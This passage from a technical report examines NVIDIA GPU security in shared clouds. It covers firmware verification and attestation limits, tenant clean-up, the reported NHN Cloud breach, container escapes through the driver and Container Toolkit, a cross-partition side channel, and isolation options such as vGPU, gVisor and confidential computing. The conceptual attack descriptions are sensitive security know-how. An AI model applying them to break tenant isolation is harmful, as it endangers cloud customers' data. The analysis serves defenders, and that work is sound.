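| Boot ROM, the first code to run | Read-only memory in the GPU chip | Yes, and nobody can rewrite it | No |
| VBIOS, which starts the card | Flash memory on the card | Yes | No |
| Firmware for the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), on Hopper and Blackwell | Probably flash memory on the card | Yes | No, it runs before the driver loads |
| Start-up code for the SEC2 security processor, on Ampere | Host | No | Yes |
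| Power management firmware, on Ampere | Inside the VBIOS | The stored copy does | No, code in the VBIOS reloads it |
| GSP firmware | Host, in files that come with the driver | No | Yes |
| Settings such as error correction (data, not code) | InfoROM, a storage area on the card | Yes | No |

The VBIOS image contains several programs. One of them, FWSEC, verifies and starts the firmware of other control processors after a reset, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. The developers of the Nova driver compiled that page from public drivers and documents, and they warn that it is current only for Ampere. NVIDIA's own overviews are less detailed, and Gu and colleagues found that some of the H100's security processors appear in them only as boxes in diagrams.

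The VBIOS also includes a small display driver for UEFI, the firmware that starts the server, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS*. If loaded, this driver runs on the host's processor before the operating system starts, so the server's own Secure Boot has to check it.

### How the GPU checks its firmware

A digital signature lets a processor check that firmware came from NVIDIA and has not changed since. But the processor making the check also runs firmware, which something else must check first. The chain of checks therefore has to begin with code that nobody can rewrite, the boot ROM. The H100 sequence below is based on the account by Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

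1. When the card receives power, the FSP starts from its boot ROM, which verifies the rest of the FSP's firmware. Some boards have a separate Microchip controller that checks the same firmware from outside the GPU.
2. The kernel module places the GSP firmware in host memory and sends the FSP the address of a small loader. The message includes a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the code), a signature and a public key for checking the signature.
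3. The FSP copies the loader and then verifies the copy. If it verified the original in host memory, the host could change the loader between the check and the copy.
4. The loader copies the main GSP firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
5. The GPU combines a secret fixed in its hardware with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that will sign its reports. A measurement is a hash of the code or settings on the card.

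The public key in step 2 comes from the driver, which an attacker may control. A signature that matches a key in the same message doesn't show that NVIDIA signed the firmware, so the GPU must also have a fixed way to recognise NVIDIA's keys. The kernel documentation doesn't describe one. The NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that a root of trust in the chip verifies both the GPU's identity key and its firmware, but doesn't explain how.

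Ampere GPUs such as the A100 have no FSP. Instead, SEC2's boot ROM verifies a program that runs with the highest privilege on the card, and that program verifies the GSP firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* explains that the GSP firmware runs at a lower privilege level, so it can't change some protected areas of GPU memory.

Signatures alone don't prevent an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw, because NVIDIA's signature on that version is still valid. A GPU needs a record of which versions to refuse. According to Nertney, this protection began with Ampere servers, where an external controller checks whether firmware has been revoked. It works only if NVIDIA revokes flawed versions, and the white paper doesn't explain when NVIDIA does so.

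### The signed report

Attestation lets someone outside the GPU examine the result. A verifier program runs in the customer's virtual machine and uses NVIDIA's nvTrust tools. It first sends a random number so that an attacker can't replay an old report. It then collects a chain of five certificates that connects the card's signing key to NVIDIA. The driver supplies three of them, including the root, so the verifier replaces the root with its own copy in case the driver is compromised. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

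The report can hold up to 64 measurements. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and VBIOS versions listed in the report and compares them with the measurements. If any value differs, the GPU fails verification. Otherwise, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

Outdated firmware could pass this comparison. The verifier chooses its reference values by the version in the report, so old firmware should match the values NVIDIA published for that version. A cloud that wants to exclude old firmware should also set a minimum version, unless NVIDIA has revoked those values.

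The report also covers less than its labels suggest. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified kernel module loaded. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the card, the VBIOS and the hardware fuses, but not the driver itself. To detect a modified nvidia.ko, a customer needs a separate report from the server's CPU about the virtual machine. The developer also asked for a way to reproduce the measurements without the GPU, but the reply did not give one, so a customer who attests an H100 is comparing it with values that only NVIDIA can confirm.

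Few GPU generations support attestation. In 2024, a reply in another forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, described support as "effectively just Hopper", with an earlier version on Ampere that was mostly a proof of concept. By June 2026, Intel (2026) listed the H100 and B200 as supported by its own verification service, which can check the CPU and GPU together. A cloud that rents out A100s or workstation cards has no equivalent report to show its customers.

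### Genuine firmware can still be faulty

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA issued a piece of firmware, and a matching measurement shows that a particular GPU loaded it. To find out whether the firmware is safe, somebody has to audit its code for mistakes.

NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin shows why the difference matters. Some of the flaws it listed were in firmware, though Security NEXT does not report how many. Suppose an H100 was running firmware with one of these flaws the day before the bulletin. The card would have started the firmware because NVIDIA had signed it. The firmware's measurements would have matched the reference values, which describe the firmware as NVIDIA released it. The customer would therefore have had a valid report for a card running flawed firmware.

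Measurements also describe the firmware as it was loaded. Nertney writes that hardware prevents anyone from changing it before the next reset, and concludes that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". Even if that is true of the code, an attacker who exploits a memory error can corrupt the data the code uses and make genuine firmware do things NVIDIA never intended. Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach attack did not alter the firmware, so a firmware report would not have revealed it.

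INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another recent firmware flaw, an out-of-bounds write in the system firmware of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, with a severity score of 8.2. It is less relevant to clouds because DGX Spark is a desktop computer, so the flaw is not evidence about data-centre cards. An attacker needs administrator privileges to exploit it, which would be a serious obstacle on most shared systems but not on a server that a tenant rents whole.

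Published attacks on firmware checks mostly concern other hardware. *FAARM* (2025) describes how Arm's Mali GPUs load control firmware from the host without checking its integrity. An attack called MOLE uses this to put malicious firmware on the GPU. FAARM would have the CPU's most privileged software verify the firmware before it loads. NVIDIA's GSP firmware also comes from the host, but the card verifies it, so the paper is too broad in describing unchecked loading as typical of GPU control processors.

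Attackers can also defeat a check that is present. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) used fault injection against the security processor in AMD's server CPUs. Fault injection disturbs a chip's power supply at the right moment to make it skip a check or get the wrong result. This processor has much the same design as NVIDIA's, with a boot ROM that starts a chain of signature checks. AMD had also encrypted some of the firmware on its newest CPUs, but the researchers decrypted it. The attack works even though the boot ROM cannot be rewritten, but it requires physical access to the server, so the threat comes from a cloud's staff or suppliers and not from someone who rents a GPU over the internet.

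### When a tenant hands back the whole machine

In a bare-metal rental, the tenant gets an entire server with no hypervisor. The tenant is the administrator, installs the operating system and can send any command to the GPU. When the rental ends, the provider gets back a machine that the tenant has fully controlled.

Much of what the tenant could have changed is easy to remove. The GSP firmware, for example, comes from the operating system's disk, and the next tenant's driver brings its own copy. Changes to the VBIOS and the InfoROM settings are harder to remove because they stay on the card. Gu and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker who controls the host can flash the VBIOS and update the firmware, but their paper does not describe a real attack.

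Nobody has publicly documented a tenant leaving malicious firmware on an NVIDIA data-centre GPU for the next customer. A tenant who altered the firmware would have to get past the signature checks. Reinstalling an old version that NVIDIA signed and has not revoked looks easier, but that version would need to have an exploitable flaw.

A tenant can leave a harmful setting behind without altering the firmware. The kernel documentation lists error correction among the settings that the InfoROM applies at later starts, along with vGPU and confidential computing mode. A tenant who turned off error correction to gain speed, meaning no harm, could leave the card more exposed to Rowhammer for the next tenant.

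The public documentation for NICo, NVIDIA's open-source software for managing bare-metal servers, describes the clean-up between tenants in detail. The table compares that clean-up with what a GPU needs.

| What a tenant could leave behind | What deals with it | What NICo's documentation provides |
|---|---|---|
| Altered driver or GSP files | Erasing the disks | An automatic erase, which must succeed unless the provider approves an exception |
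| Data in GPU memory | A reset that clears the memory | A promise to erase it, but no separate step |
| Firmware that an attacker controls while it runs | Cutting power to the card | An automatic restart; a full power drain is manual |
| Changed GPU settings | Restoring the provider's values | No step that names them |
| An old or altered VBIOS | Reflashing it and checking the measurements | A manual "firmware bundle reflash", if the provider's policy requires it |

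NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* says GPU memory is securely erased between tenants, but the steps in *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* cover disks, host memory and network adapters, but not GPU memory. The restart may erase it, since the firmware on Ampere cards clears GPU memory as it prepares error correction. A provider should test this on its own cards, because a customer's model weights could still be in memory.

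The firmware checks have a similar gap. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* includes "firmware integrity revalidation" when a tenant leaves, but it names only the firmware of the server and its network processors. NICo can also check the server's start-up measurements, but that feature is off by default, even though NVIDIA describes NICo as treating every host as untrustworthy. NVIDIA added "runtime firmware management" in version 2.1, so an operator should check whether the version it runs covers the GPU.

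A provider should start the clean-up from its own system image, because software the tenant installed could return false results. It should cut the power, reflash the VBIOS with a current version even if the card already reports that version, and restore the settings. On an H100 or B200 in a suitable server, it could then switch the GPU into confidential computing mode and verify a signed report, even if the next tenant won't use that mode. NVIDIA's procedure doesn't include this step, which would add time and require another reset.

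Gu and colleagues list the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer for remote administration, among the ways to reach a GPU's configuration without going through the operating system. If the BMC can update GPU firmware, the provider can use it to reflash the card without running any of the tenant's software, but a tenant who took over the BMC could reflash the card too. NICo blocks communication from the host to the BMC while a tenant has the machine. A GPU that checks signatures should still refuse altered firmware from a compromised BMC, though it may accept an old version.

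Operators also have to protect the clean-up software. NVIDIA's *Force deleting and rebuilding hosts* warns that one NICo command removes a server from the database without cleaning it, possibly while the tenant's system is still running. In September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NICo itself, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, scored 9.8, was a set of login credentials written into the program. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 2.0. An intruder who controlled an older version might have been able to mark an uncleaned server as clean.

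## Have real GPU clouds been broken into this way?

Attackers have broken into a real GPU cloud this way at least once. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that intruders had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers and installed malware on several of its systems, one of them a hypervisor. Security researchers had already escaped from GPU containers, with permission or without harmful intent. The breach is better evidence that attackers use this route, but the researchers have explained much more about how an escape works.

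### The breach at NHN Cloud

The known evidence begins with South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which NHN Cloud runs. The site opened in October 2023, and most of its AI chips are NVIDIA's, according to 新浪网's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), which carries a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, the online retailer Coupang and several government bodies.

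| Korean time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November, about 05:25 | First known intrusion attempt at Gwangju |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud confirms a breach |
| 5 December, about 14:00 to 18:00 | Attackers take customer data from the payment company NHN Payco |
| 6 December | NHN Cloud publishes its notice; at about 16:00 Payco discovers its own loss |
| 7 December, 09:00 | NHN Cloud restores access to its management interface in all regions |
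| 8 December | Payco announces the leak |

NHN Cloud found that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had exchanged traffic with outside systems. It blocked the attackers' IP addresses, isolated the machines they had used and reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency. It also gave customers two IP addresses to look for in their network logs. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* cautions that a match would not prove theft, and that a customer with no match could still be affected because the attackers may have used other addresses.

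The attackers made their first attempt on 29 November, but NEXO CAUSAL's *NHN Cloud confirma invasão de hipervisor na Coreia do Sul* (2026), which follows BleepingComputer's report, notes that the company was still working out when they got in. They may have had access for six days before NHN Cloud confirmed the breach, or for much less. On 4 December someone also flooded the company's Pyeongchon region with traffic, which disrupted its management console. NHN Cloud has not linked that attack to the breach.

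### From a container to a hypervisor

A GPU driver flaw normally lets a program escape from a container it is already running in, so the attackers could probably run code on an NHN Cloud machine before they exploited the driver. They could have got this access by renting a GPU, stealing a customer's account or breaking into a program that a customer had exposed to the internet. NHN Cloud has not explained how they got it.

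The published accounts also differ on what the attackers used the driver flaws to reach. *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026) says they used the flaws to enter the container environment and reached the hypervisor in a later step, and ThreatRoundup gives a similar account. CCTV says they used the flaws to break into the hypervisor itself. KBY Technologies notes that NHN Cloud has not described the route from the container environment to the hypervisor.

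The missing step matters because each possible route implies a different failure:

- *One driver flaw did everything.* This could happen if containers ran directly on a host that also ran virtual machines. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is part of the host's kernel, so a program that gains kernel privilege there also controls the virtual machines.
- *The attackers needed a second flaw.* If the containers ran inside a virtual machine, the driver flaw would have given control of that machine only. The attackers would then have needed another way out, such as a flaw in the vGPU manager.
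- *The attackers used stolen credentials.* An administrator's password or access key could have let them reach the hypervisor through NHN Cloud's own management system.

NHN Cloud's response gives some support to the third route. The company disabled the interface of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. But a careful operator would take these steps after any attack on a hypervisor, so they don't show how the attackers first reached the hypervisor.

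### How the damage spread

NHN Cloud reported no confirmed leak of personal data in its notice. Two days later NHN Payco, a sister company that runs a digital wallet, announced that attackers had taken information about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. Payco attributed the theft to an attack on an infrastructure service it used, but did not name the provider.

Fairly good evidence connects the two incidents. Payco's notice says that the attack on its provider began at about 05:25 on 29 November, the same time as the first attempt at Gwangju (김, 2026, *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*). The attackers exploited a software flaw, gained administrator rights and installed malware in the area that manages servers, which sounds like a hypervisor. NHN Cloud now believes that the breach spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo and led to Payco's data leak (차,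 2026, *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*).

A driver flaw gives an attacker control of one host, but isn't enough to reach systems at another site. The attackers also needed a network connection between the sites and either working credentials or another vulnerable system. A wallet company's membership database has no obvious need for a GPU. If NHN Cloud is right about the spread, a GPU driver flaw can harm customers who don't rent GPUs, because the provider's GPU servers may share a network or management system with its other systems.

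Encryption limited the harm to Payco's users. The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026) cites the company's assurance that the attackers did not obtain the decryption keys. Payco had encrypted names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, as well as some users' resident registration numbers and copies of identity documents. It had not encrypted dates of birth, sex, nationality or, for some users, workplace and source of funds.

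The attackers took Payco's data six days after the first attempt at Gwangju, on the same day NHN Cloud confirmed the breach. Faster detection might therefore have prevented the largest known loss, even without preventing the original break-in.

### Which flaw did they use?

Nobody has publicly identified the driver flaw, the driver version or the privileges the attackers needed. ThreatRoundup lists five flaws that NVIDIA disclosed on 30 September 2026 but says it is unknown whether any of them is connected to the attack. NVIDIA rated dozens of other flaws in the same bulletin High, so the list does not narrow down which flaw the attackers used.

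The published accounts of the breach don't mention CVE-2026-65152, a Linux kernel driver flaw that NVIDIA disclosed on 7 December, a day after NHN Cloud's notice. The flaw could plausibly help a tenant attack a host, but the timing of the disclosure is not evidence of a link to the breach.

What other clouds should learn from the breach depends on which flaw the attackers used. If it was in the September bulletin, NHN Cloud could have stopped them by installing a fix that had been available for two months. If NVIDIA did not yet know about the flaw, no update would have helped on 29 November, and NHN Cloud would have had to rely on isolation and monitoring. NHN Cloud says it has applied security patches since the breach, which shows only that some of its software needed them.

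Korean reporting has also covered NHN Cloud's security budget, which rose slightly from about 6.4 billion won in 2023 to 6.5 billion in 2025. Because revenue grew by 52.8%, security spending fell from 4.5% to 3.01% of revenue, which was still a larger share than at its rivals Naver Cloud (2.61%) and KT Cloud (1.66%). A sub-heading in 차's article describes a 2.6% fall in security investment, but that figure is the fall in dedicated staff, from 38.8 full-time equivalents to 37.8. It may be fair to criticize NHN Cloud for not hiring while its rivals were, but none of these figures shows whether its GPU drivers were out of date.

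차 also mentions an unconfirmed suggestion that the attackers used ARTEX, an AI-based tool for testing whether a network can be broken into. An automated tool could help explain how the intruders moved between data centres within a week, but skilled people can do that without one.

### IBM's container escape

A year before the NHN Cloud breach, IBM's security research team, X-Force, showed that a flaw in the kernel driver could be used to attack a cloud. Its talk "CUDA de Grâce", given at the Hexacon security conference in October 2025, presented an escape from a container on a cloud GPU service. The escape used CVE-2025-23282, a race condition caused by a missing lock around shared data in NVIDIA's Linux driver. NVIDIA fixed the flaw that month.

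IBM's team attacked the kind of cloud service that customers rent, whereas Quarkslab's exploit ran on a laptop and relied on its webcam. The usual restrictions on a cloud container evidently don't always contain a driver flaw.

Escaping a container does not necessarily expose other customers. If the provider runs each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine, the attacker still has to get past the hypervisor. IBM's demonstration is therefore evidence of a broken container boundary, but it does not prove that the team could read other customers' data.

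The case also shows that severity scores can be a poor guide to which flaws a cloud operator should fix first. An operator who dealt with the October 2025 flaws in order of score would have started with one that affects only Windows and only later reached the one that IBM used.

### Flaws in the Container Toolkit

Wiz's best-known attacks on GPU containers exploited NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, not the kernel driver. The toolkit is the host software that gives a container its GPU device files and driver libraries. It runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, but it has administrator privileges on the host and has to process container images that a tenant may have written.

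| Flaw | Fixed | Score | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | A path that the toolkit has checked will still lead to the same place when the toolkit uses it |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | The first fix covers every way to change the path |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Settings in a container image can't affect a privileged program on the host |

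With CVE-2024-0132, a malicious image could make the toolkit attach the host's entire file system to the container. The container had read-only access, but that doesn't prevent a program from connecting to the file system's sockets, which programs on the same machine use to send each other commands. Wiz could therefore connect to the host's container software and have it start a new container with full privileges.

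NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. Wiz found a way around it (CVE-2025-23359), so operators who had updated promptly in September 2024 remained exposed until the second fix. Quarkslab had a similar worry about NVIDIA's fix to the kernel driver.

CVE-2025-23266 was simpler. While preparing a container, the toolkit started a helper program on the host and passed it environment variables (named settings) from the container's image. One of these variables can make a program load extra code as it starts, so a tenant who controlled the image could make the helper run their code with the toolkit's privileges. NVIDIA could have avoided the problem by starting the helper with a clean set of variables.

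None of these three flaws is a memory error, so rewriting the toolkit in Rust would not have prevented them. Updating the kernel driver would not have fixed them either, because the toolkit is released separately. An operator who reads only the driver bulletins could have a fully patched nvidia.ko and still run a toolkit that lets a tenant take over the host.

The same toolkit flaw can also have very different consequences at different providers. The escape puts an attacker on the machine that runs the container, and the provider's design determines what is there:

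- *Other customers' containers.* On a shared host, the attacker can read their data immediately. In a virtual machine that serves one customer, there is nobody else's data to read.
- *Credentials.* A machine may hold keys that work elsewhere, for example to download every customer's images. A key limited to one customer's images is worth far less to an attacker.
- *Network access.* If the machine can reach the provider's management systems, the attacker can try to take over those as well.

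Only the first of these concerns the GPU. A provider can reduce the other two with standard security practice, whatever NVIDIA does about its software.

### How much the cases can prove

The kernel driver and the Container Toolkit have different kinds of flaws, but both accept input from a tenant's container and act on it with more privilege than the tenant has. In IBM's case and in Wiz's, the attacker only needed to run their own software in a container, which GPU services routinely let customers do. NHN Cloud's attackers may have started the same way, but the company hasn't confirmed it.

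The evidence for a wider threat comes from criminal attacks, demonstrations on real services and laboratory experiments, and each kind has weaknesses that another makes up for. The NHN Cloud breach shows that attackers have a use for driver flaws and that the damage can reach millions of people. But it is a single case, and the claim that the attackers got in through NVIDIA's driver rests on NHN Cloud's own early account. The company has some reason to emphasise a supplier's mistake over its own, though there is no sign that it has done so.

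IBM's work shows that an exploit can succeed under the conditions of a commercial service. But researchers choose targets where they expect to succeed, so their success rate does not indicate what share of GPU clouds is vulnerable. In laboratory work such as Quarkslab's exploit and GPUBreach, researchers explain every step so that others can check it, but they also choose the machine, the settings and how busy the system is.

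These cases show that a tenant can sometimes use NVIDIA's privileged software to escape from a container in a real cloud, and that providers should plan for it. They aren't enough to estimate how often it happens. South Korean law required NHN Cloud to report its breach, and the theft of Payco's data would have been hard to hide anyway. But an intruder who only copied a model's weights might never be noticed, and a provider that did notice might not have to tell the public.

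## Which ways of sharing a GPU contain a driver flaw?

Suppose a flaw in nvidia.ko lets an ordinary program run arbitrary code in the kernel by sending one malformed ioctl. On a host that runs several tenants' containers, a tenant who exploits it gains control of the host's kernel, however the operator has divided the GPU. In a virtual machine, the tenant gains control of only that machine's kernel and needs a different flaw to reach other tenants.

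| Arrangement | Kernel the attacker controls | What still protects other tenants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers with time-slicing | The host's | Nothing on that host | Little idle hardware, but tenants slow each other down |
| Containers with Multi-Process Service | The host's | Nothing on that host | Little idle hardware; small programs run side by side |
| Containers with MIG | The host's | Nothing on that host | Steady speed, but other tenants can't use an idle partition |
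| vGPU | The virtual machine's | The hypervisor and NVIDIA's vGPU manager | Some overhead and a licence fee |
| Passthrough | The virtual machine's | The hypervisor, the IOMMU and the card's firmware | Close to full speed, but each tenant needs a whole GPU |
| Container in its own small virtual machine | The small machine's | The same as for passthrough | As for passthrough, plus memory and start-up time for each machine |
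| Bare metal | The tenant's own server's | Network controls, and a clean-up before the next rental | Full speed, but each tenant needs a whole server |

The costs depend heavily on the workload, so the last column gives only their usual direction.

### Time-slicing and Multi-Process Service

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains that an administrator can present one GPU as several "replicas" and give each to a different pod, Kubernetes' unit of one or more containers. The replicas have no memory or fault isolation from each other, so one tenant's program can use up memory that another needs, and a fault in one program can stop the others.

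Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on the GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. Microsoft notes that this makes better use of the card. Multi-Process Service also leaves those programs vulnerable to GPUBreach.

Neither method affects the hypothetical flaw, because the ioctl reaches the kernel before the GPU has any work to schedule.

### MIG divides the card but not the driver

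MIG divides the GPU itself much more strongly. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own cache banks, memory controllers and connections between them, so one tenant's heavy load can't slow another's work. An operator can create up to seven partitions on one card, and a program crash in one should not affect the others.

The containers that use those partitions still call the same nvidia.ko on the host. An attacker who controls the host's kernel can read every container's host memory without changing the partitions. The attacker could also change them, since that requires only administrator rights.

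However, using MIG does not always mean sharing a driver. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* lists containers on bare metal, passthrough and vGPU as supported ways to use MIG. A customer whose provider advertises "MIG isolation" still has to ask which kernel runs the driver.

### PAGE404: a leak between MIG partitions

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) showed that MIG's division of the hardware is also incomplete on the GH200, a newer NVIDIA product that joins an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly. If it reads the same region often enough, the driver moves the data to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

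The GPU has 256 counters to track those reads, and all MIG partitions share them. Each counter covers a 2-megabyte region, and by default the driver moves a 64-kilobyte page once the count reaches 256. A program that reads many regions takes over counters that a program in another partition was using. The driver then fails to move the second program's page on time, which the second program can detect by timing its reads.

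The other leak is in the driver, which handles these moves one after another for all tenants. A tenant who allocates memory or starts a program can therefore delay another tenant's move. An attacker who times their own moves learns something about the neighbour's activity.

The researchers tested the leaks as a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass messages that the isolation should block, and as a side channel, in which the attacker spies on a program that isn't cooperating.

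| Test across MIG partitions | Result |
|---|---|
| Covert channel through the counters | 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors |
| Covert channel through driver delays | 8,100 bits a second with 4% errors, but only about half of the runs worked |
| Identifying which of 25 CUDA programs a neighbour runs | About 94% accuracy |
| Identifying which of 20 language models a neighbour runs | Up to 94% accuracy |
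| Identifying which of 25 processor benchmarks a neighbour runs | Up to 89% accuracy |
| Estimating the combined length of a prompt and its answer | Average error of 4.6 tokens (pieces of words) |

In the benchmark test, the victim did not use the GPU. The figure for language models fell to 72%, still far above chance for 20 models, when the researchers trained their classifier on a machine at the research facility CloudLab and tested it on one at the cloud company Lambda. The prompt-length test is weaker evidence because it used only 20 prompts to one small model, which handled them one at a time, whereas a commercial service usually processes many requests together.

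PAGE404 breaks the isolation between MIG partitions used by containers on one host. It doesn't read another tenant's memory, escape from a container or cross a hypervisor, so an attacker can't use it to steal weights or prompt text.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue, saying that the leaked information was coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the information is coarse, and many customers won't care if another tenant learns which model they run. But its point about NVLink does not address the shared counters or the shared driver, which cause the leak.

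Researchers had found gaps in MIG before. A 2023 study found that partitions shared a cache of address translations, and more recent work found a leak between their data caches. The PAGE404 researchers recommend giving each partition its own counters and separating tenants' work inside the driver. vGPU would give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support it on Arm systems such as the GH200. The researchers warn that even if it did, the delays might reappear in the vGPU manager.

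### vGPU puts a manager on the host

With vGPU, each tenant has a virtual machine whose kernel runs its own copy of NVIDIA's driver. The hypothetical flaw would give the attacker control of that virtual machine's kernel, which the tenant usually controls already.

The virtual machines can share the card in two ways. According to NVIDIA, in time-sliced mode each machine has exclusive use of the GPU's engines during its turn. In MIG-backed mode, each machine has its own partition. An older NVIDIA comparison lists up to ten time-sliced machines or seven MIG-backed ones on an A100. With the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, NVIDIA introduced a combination of the two modes, in which several virtual machines take turns within one partition.

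NVIDIA promises strong hardware-based isolation of memory and faults on the card in these modes, but tenants also share the vGPU manager on the host. A tenant with administrator rights in a virtual machine can replace the guest driver and send requests to the manager that NVIDIA's own driver would never make.

Such a tenant doesn't need the ioctl flaw, because one flaw in the vGPU manager could be enough, such as the one NVIDIA scored 9.9 in September 2026. vGPU removes the direct route from a container's ioctl to the host's kernel, but it adds a shared manager whose code outsiders can't read. An operator who chooses vGPU for its isolation has to update that manager as urgently as an operator of shared containers updates nvidia.ko.

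### Passthrough, small virtual machines and bare metal

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that virtual machines don't share GPUs under passthrough, so the host needs neither the vGPU manager nor nvidia.ko. The tenant's kernel can send the firmware any message. But a tenant who takes over the GSP can't read the rest of the host's memory through it, because the IOMMU confines the card to that tenant's virtual machine.

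A provider can use the open-source software Kata Containers to run each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Customers still supply ordinary container images. In this setup, the hypothetical flaw exposes the other containers in the same pod, which normally belong to the same customer.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers describe a design that combines Kata, passthrough and encrypted GPU computing on platforms such as the H100 and H200. The design suggests that NVIDIA considers a separate kernel worthwhile for customers with sensitive data. However, a customer who needs a small fraction of a GPU would have to pay for all of it.

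On bare metal, the tenant already controls the only kernel on the server, so the ioctl flaw matters only if an outsider has broken into one of the tenant's programs. With no hypervisor to protect the hardware, the provider depends on network controls during the rental and a thorough clean-up afterwards.

### How much does gVisor's filter block?

An operator who runs several tenants on one kernel can put gVisor between them and the driver. Its nvproxy component, which handles GPU calls, limits which requests a container can send to the driver.

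gVisor's nvproxy makes available only the NVIDIA device files for the driver as a whole, unified memory and individual GPUs. It does not provide access to the display modules or the files that mainly control MIG. By default, it also allows only the driver features for computing and basic management. An operator can add graphics and video, but gVisor's documentation warns that this exposes more of the host's driver.

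nvproxy has a list of permitted ioctls for each driver version. Its developers built the lists by running many GPU programs and seeing which ioctls the programs needed. Linux enforces the list on gVisor's own process, so an attacker who takes over that process still can't send the driver an ioctl outside the list.

The filter therefore stops the hypothetical flaw only if CUDA programs don't need the command that contains it. Quarkslab's null-pointer flaw, for example, was in a command that ordinary programs use to map memory, so a filter that checked only the command number would not have blocked it.

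gVisor might still have stopped the rest of Quarkslab's attack. The exploit relied on a buffer from Linux's video system and on ordinary system calls to the host's kernel, and gVisor handles most such calls in its own substitute kernel. A flaw that gives an attacker a direct write to kernel memory would leave fewer later steps to block.

The gVisor documentation describes gVisor as "much less effective" against flaws in NVIDIA's drivers than against other kernel flaws, and says that gVisor does not validate DMA buffers. The original gVisor proposal excluded extra isolation between GPU workloads from its goals. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* page, which covers gVisor in Google's Kubernetes service, tells customers not to use GPU time-sharing in sandboxed pods because time-sharing doesn't fully isolate them.

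gVisor can also delay the update that would fix a flaw. The layout of NVIDIA's commands may change with any release, so nvproxy accepts only driver versions that its developers have added, and they follow the versions available in Google's service. An operator elsewhere might have a corrected driver from NVIDIA and no gVisor release that supports it. A setting can force nvproxy to treat the new driver as an older one, but the developers don't officially support this.

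The filter probably slows programs only slightly. The gVisor project calls the slowdown negligible, which is plausible for long computations because most GPU work bypasses the kernel once the program has set up its memory. So for a provider committed to shared hosts, the filter is worth using despite its gaps.

### Confidential computing protects the tenant from the host

The arrangements above protect a cloud and its other customers from a malicious tenant. GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation, protects a tenant's data from the host, including from an intruder who has taken control of the host.

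A cloud can pass a GPU through to a virtual machine whose memory the server's processor encrypts, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The GPU can't read that memory, so the driver and the GPU exchange data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts data and places it there. The GPU copies it, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return the same way. Both sides count the messages, so an attacker can't record one and send it again later.

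| Data | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory on the host | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted in NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode | Encrypted in multi-GPU mode |
| The GPU's own memory | Not encrypted, but the card blocks access from the host | Sources disagree about the B100 and B200 |

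NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes NVLink traffic on Blackwell as encrypted.

Papers disagree about whether NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their memory, which matters if an attacker could physically access the chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100 does, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) says that neither Hopper nor Blackwell encrypts its high-bandwidth memory, because doing so would delay every access too much. NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing (2025) are more consistent with *CloakLM*. They mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory chips are separate from the GPU, but not for the B200.

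### Who stays in the trusted base

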